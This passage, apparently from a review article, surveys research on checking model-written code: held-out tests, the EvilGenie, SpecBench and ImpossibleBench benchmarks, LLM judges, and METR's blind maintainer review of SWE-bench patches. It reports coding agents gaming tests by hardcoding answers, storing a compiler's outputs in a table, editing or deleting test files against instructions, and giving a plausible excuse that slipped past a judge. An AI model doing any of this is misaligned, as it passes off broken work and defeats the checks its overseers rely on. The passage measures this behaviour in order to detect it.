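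Xie and colleagues used eight accepted human solutions per AtCoder problem as references, with slow but simple brute-force programs to settle disagreements. They also compared each finding with the outputs of a larger sample of accepted programs, and withdrew 125 findings because the majority agreed with the program they had flagged. All but two of these came from a single problem, so even eight solutions can share a mistake. Solutions written by language models are even riskier as references. On a separate set of recent problems, there were 15 cases in which more model-written programs gave the same wrong answer than gave the human references' answer.

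New inputs also have to obey the rules of the problem. In the ticket problem, failing on a queue with a 10-rouble note doesn't show that a program is wrong, because the statement allows only three kinds of note. Xie and colleagues had a language model write a checker for each problem from the statement alone, and discarded any input the checker rejected. This removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on forbidden inputs and left 906. People then examined 203 of the remaining findings and found none mistaken.

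In a reviewer study, labelling errors can also be found by checking the programs on which the reviewer and the tests disagree. This works well for false rejections. In the earlier example with 10 false rejections, the reviewer approved 24 programs that the suite had labelled incorrect, and an expert who examined those 24 would find that 9 were correct. Fixing their labels would lower the measured rate from 40% to 29%, close to the true 30%. On the matched problems in the APPS experiment, the same check would cover roughly 80 programs.

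Checking only the programs on which the reviewer and the suite disagree can make the estimated false acceptance rate less accurate. In the example with 10 missed programs, the reviewer approved 8, agreeing with the suite, so those 8 would not be checked again. An expert would find only the two that the reviewer had rejected. Relabelling those two would change the measured rate from 20 out of 50, or 40%, to 20 out of 52, or 38%, which is further from the true 47%.

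Experts therefore also need to check a random sample of programs that both the reviewer and the tests accepted. In this example, 8 of the 40 programs that both accepted are wrong, so a sample of 20 would contain about four wrong programs.

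## Agents that pass only the tests they can see

The model in the APPS experiment got better at passing easy tests over many rounds of rewarded attempts. A coding agent can reach the same result faster because it usually runs tests while it works. If it can also open the test files, it can read or change the expected answers and so fit a program to the tests within a single task.

### Contest problems with open test files

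The May 2026 version of *EvilGenie* uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. For each problem, the researchers held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent then had ten minutes in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, the remaining test cases with their expected answers, and a script that ran the solution on those cases. It could read, edit and run all four.

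The researchers sorted suspicious behaviour into three types. A program has **hardcoded answers** if it recognises particular test inputs and returns stored results, or reads the results from the test file. An agent has **altered the tests** if it changes the cases or the script that runs them. A **heuristic solution** follows a rule that works on many of the tests but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, Claude Code wrote one that tried every possibility for small inputs and answered 0 for all large ones.

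*EvilGenie* counts hardcoding and altered tests as reward hacking. It puts heuristics in a milder category, "misaligned behavior", because a heuristic may be the best an agent can do on a problem it cannot solve. The line between heuristics and honest mistakes is also blurry. The total-only ticket program would be a mistake if its author believed the total was enough, and a heuristic if the author knew better but noticed that the tests passed.

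Nine of the 154 problems are "ambiguous", meaning their tests reject some correct answers or break the problem's own rules. In one, the program receives a number N and must print a pair of numbers with a certain property. When N is 1, any pair (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent is very unlikely to pass that test without copying the answer.

### What three agents did

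The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On the 145 unambiguous problems, the results were:

| Outcome | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt, right program | 42.1% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate attempt, wrong program | 35.2% | 21.4% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
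| Hardcoded answers | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Altered tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded answers for four, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. That is 9 of 27 attempts, compared with 4 of 435 on the unambiguous problems. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the large difference between ambiguous and unambiguous problems suggests that broken tests make agents much more likely to hardcode answers.

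Claude Code's 20.7% rate of heuristic programs stands out in the table. *EvilGenie* suggests that the agent's working style may have contributed to its shortcuts, because it made many small edits and kept receiving reminders that tests were failing. But the 20.7% depends heavily on GPT-5's classifications. The researchers read a program GPT-5 called heuristic only if it passed every test or another detector had flagged it. Most of the programs GPT-5 called heuristic failed a visible test, so people probably never checked most of those labels.

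### What the held-out tests caught

Besides running the held-out tests, the researchers checked for changes to the test files and had language models judge each final program. People then reviewed 27 flagged cases and spot-checked the rest. Programs that none of the three methods flagged normally counted as legitimate, so the true number of hacks could be higher.

The published percentages can be turned back into counts. For the three agents together, the 435 programs for unambiguous problems divide as follows:

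| | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the test file | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nine programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Four of them were legitimate attempts that each failed only one held-out test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. Requiring two failures before flagging a program would have cleared all four, but it might also have missed some of the hacks. On the ambiguous problems, five more programs passed only the visible tests, and all five were hacks.

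Of the 36 hacks and heuristics on unambiguous problems, 27 also failed a visible test. These include two of Claude Code's three hardcoded programs (*EvilGenie* reports all three in its text, but its table implies two), which stored answers for only a few of the test cases. A developer would discard programs that fail visible tests. They matter more to someone measuring how often agents try to game tests, because a study limited to programs that pass the visible tests would miss three quarters of the attempts found here.

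Another four of the 36 passed every test. One was a correct program by Gemini CLI, which counted as a hack because the agent had edited the test script. The other three were heuristics by Claude Code, and they passed because the tests covered too few kinds of input. So if a developer had kept every program that passed the visible tests, eight would have been hacks or heuristics that didn't solve the problem, and the held-out tests would have caught five of those eight.

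Ten held-out tests are a weak check on a heuristic that fits most of the suite they were drawn from. A heuristic that gives the right answer on 95% of the suite's inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 60% of the time. The held-out tests also miss any error that the full suite misses, as with the APPS tests that let wrong programs through.

The check for changed files found no wrong programs. It flagged six of Gemini CLI's attempts, the one edit and five deletions, and all six programs were correct. The agent deleted the files after its program passed, probably because its training had taught it to clean up its own test files.

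### Larger programs and larger gaps

Contest solutions are short enough for a person to read. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI asked agents to build much larger software from scratch. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The researchers wrote a reference program for each task to confirm that the tests could be passed.

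The held-out tests in *EvilGenie* are a random sample of the original suite. In *SpecBench* they are deliberately more demanding. For a database, the visible tests check one operation at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, while the held-out tests combine several operations in one query. A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average. The score is the difference between the shares of tests passed,

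$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

which Zhao and colleagues call the "reward hacking gap".

Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but none reached zero. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so tasks of similar size could still have very different gaps.

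Four programs described by Zhao and colleagues show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex | 97% | 0% | 97 points | Stored answers to the visible tests |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 points | Each feature works alone, but they don't work together |
| C compiler by Claude, with human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points | Accepts invalid programs |
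| Earlier C compiler from the Codex run | 53% | 43% | 10 points | A real compiler, but incomplete |

For the first compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table, so its own program does not compile anything. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a deliberate exploit, and it is hard to see it as anything else. They say explicitly that the database's faults were not deliberate. The agent had written separate code for each feature, which was enough to pass tests that checked one feature at a time. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, they found faults like the database's much more often than exploits.

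Zhao and colleagues still count every positive gap as reward hacking because, they argue, the specification already requires everything in the held-out tests. That definition is too broad to measure gaming. Queries that combine several features are harder to get right, so even an agent that tried its best would usually score lower on them. The unfinished compiler in the last row has a 10-point gap, although they call it genuine.

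The 46 visible tests for the C compiler check features such as arithmetic and pointers, but 61 of the 299 held-out tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one could score 100% on the visible tests and about 80% on the held-out tests. The human-supervised compiler had much the same fault. Its developer had relied on an established suite of over 900 C programs, which checks whether valid code runs correctly but not whether a compiler rejects invalid code. That suite also supplied 150 of the 299 held-out tests, so that compiler would probably have had a larger gap on tests that were new to it.

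A small gap doesn't prove quality either, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap is most useful to someone who already knows the visible score and wants to know how far it overstates what the program can do.

### When selection and extra tests backfire

Codex wrote both compilers in a single run. The search software repeatedly prompted it for a new version and kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. Codex first wrote the real compiler, which had 7,900 lines, and later the table of stored answers. The software chose the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, while the real compiler passed 53%. That choice lowered the score on the held-out tests from 43% to 0%.

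More attempts did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues found that the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search and the worst gaps often grew. In an earlier version of their study, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The difference between the share that ran faster in isolation and the share that sped up a full training job grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 attempts to 57.8 after 100.

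They also tried giving agents better visible tests, including some that combined features. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several tasks it hardly moved. Better tests seem to help when the agent could have written the harder code but had no reason to, and to help less when the task is beyond its ability. The database result is rough because that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one changes a program's score by about nine points.

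### Tests that no correct program can pass

An experimenter can avoid guessing about causes by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing problems so that they contradicted the task. In the ticket problem, this would mean changing the expected answer for "25 100" from "no" to "yes". A correct program then fails, so any agent that passes has departed from its instructions.

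Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each problem. One changes a single expected answer in the tests. The other keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the two contradict each other. A language model wrote the changes for 103 problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers ran the real fix and the unfixed code against the altered tests, and removed any problem where either passed.

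The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the task. On SWE-bench problems with one changed answer, they passed anyway at these rates:

| Model | Passed impossible tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

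On the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer, GPT-5's rate was only 2.9%.

All of these passes broke the instructions, but some of the resulting programs may have been correct. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a test by reversing a check that the experimenters had made wrong, and *EvilGenie* calls many such repairs arguably desirable. Zhong and colleagues found that on problems with contradictory tests, the Claude models passed mainly by editing the tests (more than 79% of the cases they classified), while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote programs that special-cased the tests. Only special-casing necessarily leaves a fault in the program. Finding out how many programs were wrong would require running the original, unaltered tests on them.

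The wording of the instructions greatly affected pass rates on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and not to force the code to pass. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. These prompts made no significant difference to performance on the ordinary problems. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's pass rate fell from 66% to 54%.

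When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests cut the rate to nearly zero for every model, but it lowered performance on ordinary problems because the agents lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored that performance and prevented them from cheating by changing the tests, though they could still cheat in other ways.

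### Language models as judges

If held-out tests can't distinguish a hack from a mistake, someone has to read the program, and human review is slow. *EvilGenie* gave language models the problem statement and the final program and asked them to classify the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. It then compared their answers with human verdicts on the 308 programs written by Codex and Claude Code.

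| Judge | False alarms, unambiguous | Missed hacks, unambiguous | False alarms, ambiguous | Missed hacks, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

*EvilGenie* concludes that the better judges are highly effective on unambiguous problems and that held-out tests add little. The judges raised few false alarms on hundreds of legitimate programs, which is good evidence that they rarely flag legitimate code. The evidence on missed hacks is much weaker, because the comparison includes only 12 true hacks and the tables of outcomes show just four on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed three hacks in ten would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. The judges also helped choose which programs people read,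 so a hack that all of them missed would probably not have been counted.

Both of GPT-5's misses came from a problem with a faulty test. The problem requires positive integers, but the test's expected answer contains 0. GPT-5, working as the agent, had added a special case to match that answer. The judges never saw the tests, so the special case could have looked to them like an ordinary slip. Two of the false alarms came from programs that computed the right answer and then printed it with the exact number of decimals the tests required.

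*ImpossibleBench* offers a much larger trial, because every pass on an impossible problem counts as cheating without anyone having to review it. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to examine 193 such cases from LiveCodeBench and 2,371 from SWE-bench. The models detected 86% to 89% of the LiveCodeBench cases. On SWE-bench, where a change can involve many files, Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%.

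In some of the missed cases, the agent gave a plausible explanation for its code. One task was to stop a piece of database software from using outdated names for two settings, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility". The judge accepted this explanation and approved the incorrect code, as a human reviewer might well have done. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

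These judges are all models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better. But the drop from contest problems to real projects is a good reason not to assume that the *EvilGenie* result holds for larger software. A combination of methods that takes little work is probably more useful there. Held-out tests can find programs that fail on new inputs, and a judge or a person can then look for the cause and check a random sample of the programs that passed.

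### Newer models

*EvilGenie* also compared ten models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, using the same basic agent software for each. It found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell with each step up in capability. This comparison used GPT-5 as the judge and did not use the held-out tests.

The hacking rate on a fixed set of problems can fall even if models haven't become less inclined to cheat. Suppose a model hacks one in ten of the problems that it can't solve honestly. If it can solve 40% of the set, it hacks 6% of all problems. A later model that can solve 80% hacks only 2%, even if it still hacks one in ten of the problems it can't solve. *EvilGenie* acknowledges that hacking may simply have moved to harder tasks.

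Results from harder tasks suggest the opposite. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines five sets of agent tasks, including SWE-bench Pro. It reports that confirmed violations generally increased with successive model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though not at every step. It compares models only on tasks that all of them had apparently passed, which removes much of the effect of a rising solve rate. But a task counts as a violation if any attempt at it was one, and the models did not all have the same access to the internet or to the history of the code. Some of the increase may therefore come from models having more opportunities to commit violations.

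According to *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes results on coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests 5% of the time, and an automated classifier flagged 14% of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. The improvement is large, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic did not release the tasks or say how accurate the classifier was. It is also unclear whether the 5% is a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests.

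Later figures cover impossible problems rather than held-out tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. The newer model hacked less often, particularly when told not to.

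## Maintainers reviewing patches that passed the tests

Wen and colleagues used held-out tests to grade people's verdicts on programs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later treated human verdicts as the standard instead. It asked maintainers, the people who run real software projects, to review model-written patches that had passed the held-out tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of these patches, even after adjusting for how often they reject good human-written ones.

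A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main copy. They want the change to work, follow the project's conventions, and be easy to maintain. They may therefore reject a correct patch, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests missed a mistake.

### The blind review

The patches were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs two sets of tests on each patch, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. The "Fail-to-Pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The "Pass-to-Pass" tests pass on the original code and should still pass after the fix.

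METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, ranging from the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 model-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The main results use only those 265 and assume that maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, the fixes the projects had originally merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable.

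Unlike the APPS reviewers, a maintainer could see several models' patches for one bug, and might have become stricter or more lenient over time. METR found no sign of this. The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points with each further round of review (standard error 3.7).

### Adjusting for rejected human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because all the human patches passed the tests.

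After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps make it possible to work out the underlying rates. If $p$ is the percentage of patches that passed the tests and $m$ the percentage that maintainers would merge, then

$$p - m = 34.9, \qquad p - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

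This gives about 58% for $p$ and 23% for $m$. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written patches. Dividing 39% by 68% gives 58%, so the adjusted rejection rate is closer to 40% than to 50%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives an unadjusted rejection rate of between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

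The adjustment treats maintainers as if they sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's patches is really mergeable, and that maintainers accept 68% of those and a share $b$ of the rest. Then

$$\text{merge rate} = 0.68q + b(1-q).$$

If maintainers let some bad patches through, the adjusted figures for the models are too high. With a merge rate of 34%, $q$ is 50% if $b$ is zero, but only 41% if $b$ is 10%.

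The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 39% of human patches, well below the interval.

Many of the rejected human patches were nearly good enough. Maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more. METR therefore repeated the comparison with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, so missing finishing touches don't explain most of it.

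After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the pytest figure may reflect one strict reviewer as much as the project.

### Reasons for rejection

METR asked for one main reason per rejection, and the reasons have different implications for the tests:

| Main reason | Meaning | Did the tests miss a mistake? |
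|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch has bugs or doesn't fix the reported problem | Yes, the Fail-to-Pass tests should have caught it |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something unrelated | Yes, the Pass-to-Pass tests should have caught it |
| Code quality | The patch is verbose or ignores the project's standards | No, the tests don't measure this |

If the maintainer was right, a rejection for either of the first two reasons is a false acceptance by the test suite. A rejection for code quality counts only against reading a test score as the share of bugs that a model can fix to a maintainer's satisfaction, not against using the tests to measure correctness.

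The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Pattern in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Baseline for the later Claude models |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more core failures that the tests had missed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few additional acceptable patches; more that failed only on code quality |
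| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly an improvement in code quality over Opus 4 |

Comparing several of these models by tests alone would have been misleading. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its work. GPT-5 and Opus 4 look equal by their test results, but GPT-5's code was less acceptable to maintainers. Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more problems than Opus 4, and the tests could not detect most of its improvement.

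The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, which the tests had missed. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, whom LeadDev interviewed, noticed that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code. That would make sense if the Pass-to-Pass tests are better than the Fail-to-Pass tests. Projects build up their general tests over years, whereas the Fail-to-Pass tests often come from the author of a single fix, who may not have considered how a different fix could go wrong.

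A maintainer's claim that a patch doesn't work can also be mistaken. The maintainers had no working test tools, and the APPS reviewers made many errors even though they could run the code. Maintainers know their own projects far better than students know a new contest problem, so their verdicts deserve more trust, but METR could still check them by asking for an input on which the rejected patch gives the wrong result and confirming that the original human patch gives the right one. Each confirmed case would prove that the test suite had accepted a faulty patch, and the input could become a new test.

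Maintainers' judgments of code quality are harder to check. Ritter attributes them largely to the maintainer's own opinion, and the maintainers did reject some human patches, which partly supports him. But they accepted human patches much more often than model-written ones, even though they applied the same opinions to both and weren't told which patches were human.

### Valid patches that failed the tests

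The study also looked for false rejections, where the tests fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. On one problem (3.7%), a maintainer accepted a failed patch. At that rate, false rejections would reduce the unadjusted gap by less than two percentage points, because only about 42% of all patches failed the tests.

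This small sample does not seriously conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark's problems. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not pick the 31 patches at random. Maintainers reject a third of good human patches, so they would also overlook some valid patches here. Dividing by 68% to correct for this, as in the main analysis, raises the estimate from 3.7% to about 5%.

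### How the review differed from ordinary practice

METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests. METR meant this to make up for the missing automatic checks that projects normally run on every pull request, which would not work on such old versions of the code. Knowing this may have made maintainers less inclined to look for bugs, so there could be more functional errors than they reported. It may also have left them more time to find fault with style. A study could separate these effects by telling only half the reviewers about the tests.

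Other conditions favoured the models. METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which are a common reason to send a patch back, and removed stray debugging files before the review. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had merged them years earlier. If that made the maintainers more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap too large. They could also have guessed from a patch's style that a model wrote it.

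The most important difference between the agents and human contributors is probably that the agents had only one attempt. When a human contributor's patch is too long or ignores a naming rule, reviewers point this out and the contributor sends a new version. The 47 human patches had usually been through this process already. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

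Merge rates from ordinary use look much better for agents. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou studied 25,264 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub between May and July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), projects merged about 81% of the pull requests that one person reviewed and 80% of those that involved several people. In 78.9% of all cases, one developer alone read the agent's code, made any necessary changes and dealt with the pull request. These developers were often merging code that they had requested and then repaired, while METR's maintainers judged agents' code unmodified.

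A merge on GitHub can also involve very little review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, counts 306 fixes that the agent's own operator merged, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97% have no written comment from a person. In one case, the owner of an audio project merged a 19-line fix by Codex after four minutes. The 80% merge rate therefore shows how often developers use agents' code, and is weaker evidence of quality than METR's 39%.

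### The earlier study of harder tasks

METR had made a smaller comparison seven months earlier, described in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing library Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. The human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

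The agent could not see the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (95% interval of ±19 points). METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but the researchers judged none of the 15 mergeable.

| Problem found in review | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
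| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

Patches that passed the tests had much better core functionality than those that failed, but the researchers could infer little about the patches' other qualities from the test results. The one patch that passed without working properly is another false acceptance by the test suite.

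Four patches are too few to conclude that agents never wrote mergeable code for large tasks. If 39% of test-passing patches were acceptable, as in the 2026 study, all four would be rejected about one time in seven. The earlier standard was also stricter, since it required new tests. But every patch had at least three of the five problems, so each would still have had at least two if the researchers had ignored missing tests.

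One task was to write a function that cuts a string without splitting characters such as emoji, some of which a computer stores in several pieces. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, and the reviewers considered it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer, checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily, and counted characters with new code when the library already had a function for that. The reviewers estimated that the whole patch needed 15 minutes of repairs.

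In another task, the agent had to write a function that runs a given operation on every item in a list. Its version returned the list afterwards and skipped empty positions, while the human version returned nothing and did not skip them. No test covered either difference, the instructions were unclear about which behaviour was right, and the reviewer was unsure. In such cases, a maintainer has to decide which behaviour is correct before anyone can test for it.

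The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. The 26 minutes is a third of the average time the developers took to do the whole task, so a patch that passes the tests can save a lot of work and still be far from finished.

### Newer models

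It is unclear whether the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate is growing. In the 2026 study, the pass rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate, but with a standard error of 5.5, this falls short of the usual level of statistical significance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the difference was in the opposite direction.

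Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyses the merge rates and concludes, more pessimistically, that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. It fits a line to four of the models, predicts the fifth, and repeats this for each model in turn. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. Five models are too few to support the conclusion, because one unusual model can badly tilt a line fitted to four points, and a flat line may then predict better even if there is real improvement. GPT-5, which has weak code quality and comes late in the series, has this effect. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of the same title also object that the data mix flagship models with cheaper ones and stop before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear step forward.

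Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with later models, so the evidence on them is indirect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that recent models speed developers up, whereas early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. This would be consistent with patches needing less repair, but METR now considers its method for measuring the speed-up unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part.

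*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Lite. Opus 4.6, the newer model, solved 133 problems, and Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 problems that both solved, two automatic tools for finding security, reliability and maintenance problems showed no significant difference between the two models' patches. A comparison of two DeepSeek models gave the same result. Such tools don't check patches against a project's own conventions, so they could miss improvements that a maintainer would welcome.

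Newer benchmarks try to build the maintainer's judgement into the score. Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "basic" solve rate, which depends only on behavioural tests, and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also depends on whether the code is bloated and whether it follows the project's usual practice. Claude Opus 5 had a basic rate of 62.1%. Unlike a single combined score, the two rates show how much of a model's shortfall comes from quality.

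In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at the company Cognition combine essential requirements and quality in a single score. They had more than 20 maintainers write 150 tasks for their own projects, along with the conditions for merging a solution. A patch that fails any essential condition, or "blocker", scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If it used the same settings throughout, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50, so the result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Since tests are among the blockers, the scores don't show how many patches worked but were unfit to merge. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it makes the coding agent Devin, and it keeps the tasks private.

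One published example shows how a blocker can catch a problem that a test would miss. The task was to send every warning in a program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is the same as if all the lines had gone through the function, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer's condition still rules the patch out, because if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there and the rest would still appear on the screen.

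## Experiments that change what the reviewer sees

METR's maintainers had no working test tools, and the APPS reviewers could do little more than run a program on their own inputs. Other researchers have given people extra help, such as the values a program computes as it runs, the program divided into steps, or a written list of suspected bugs. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. They also used different ground truths, and only the experiment with divided programs scored people's work with hidden tests.

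### Showing values as the code runs

Running model-written code seems to be the most common way to check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 accounts from researchers who had used an AI tool to program. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher described running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported. The study did not test the code, so it can't show how well these methods work.

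In live programming, the editor displays the value of each variable beside each line and updates the display whenever the code changes. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this display helps people judge a model's suggestions. Of their 17 participants, 15 were students and two were professional engineers. Eight had the live display, while the other nine had a "Run" button and had to add print statements to see anything but the final output.

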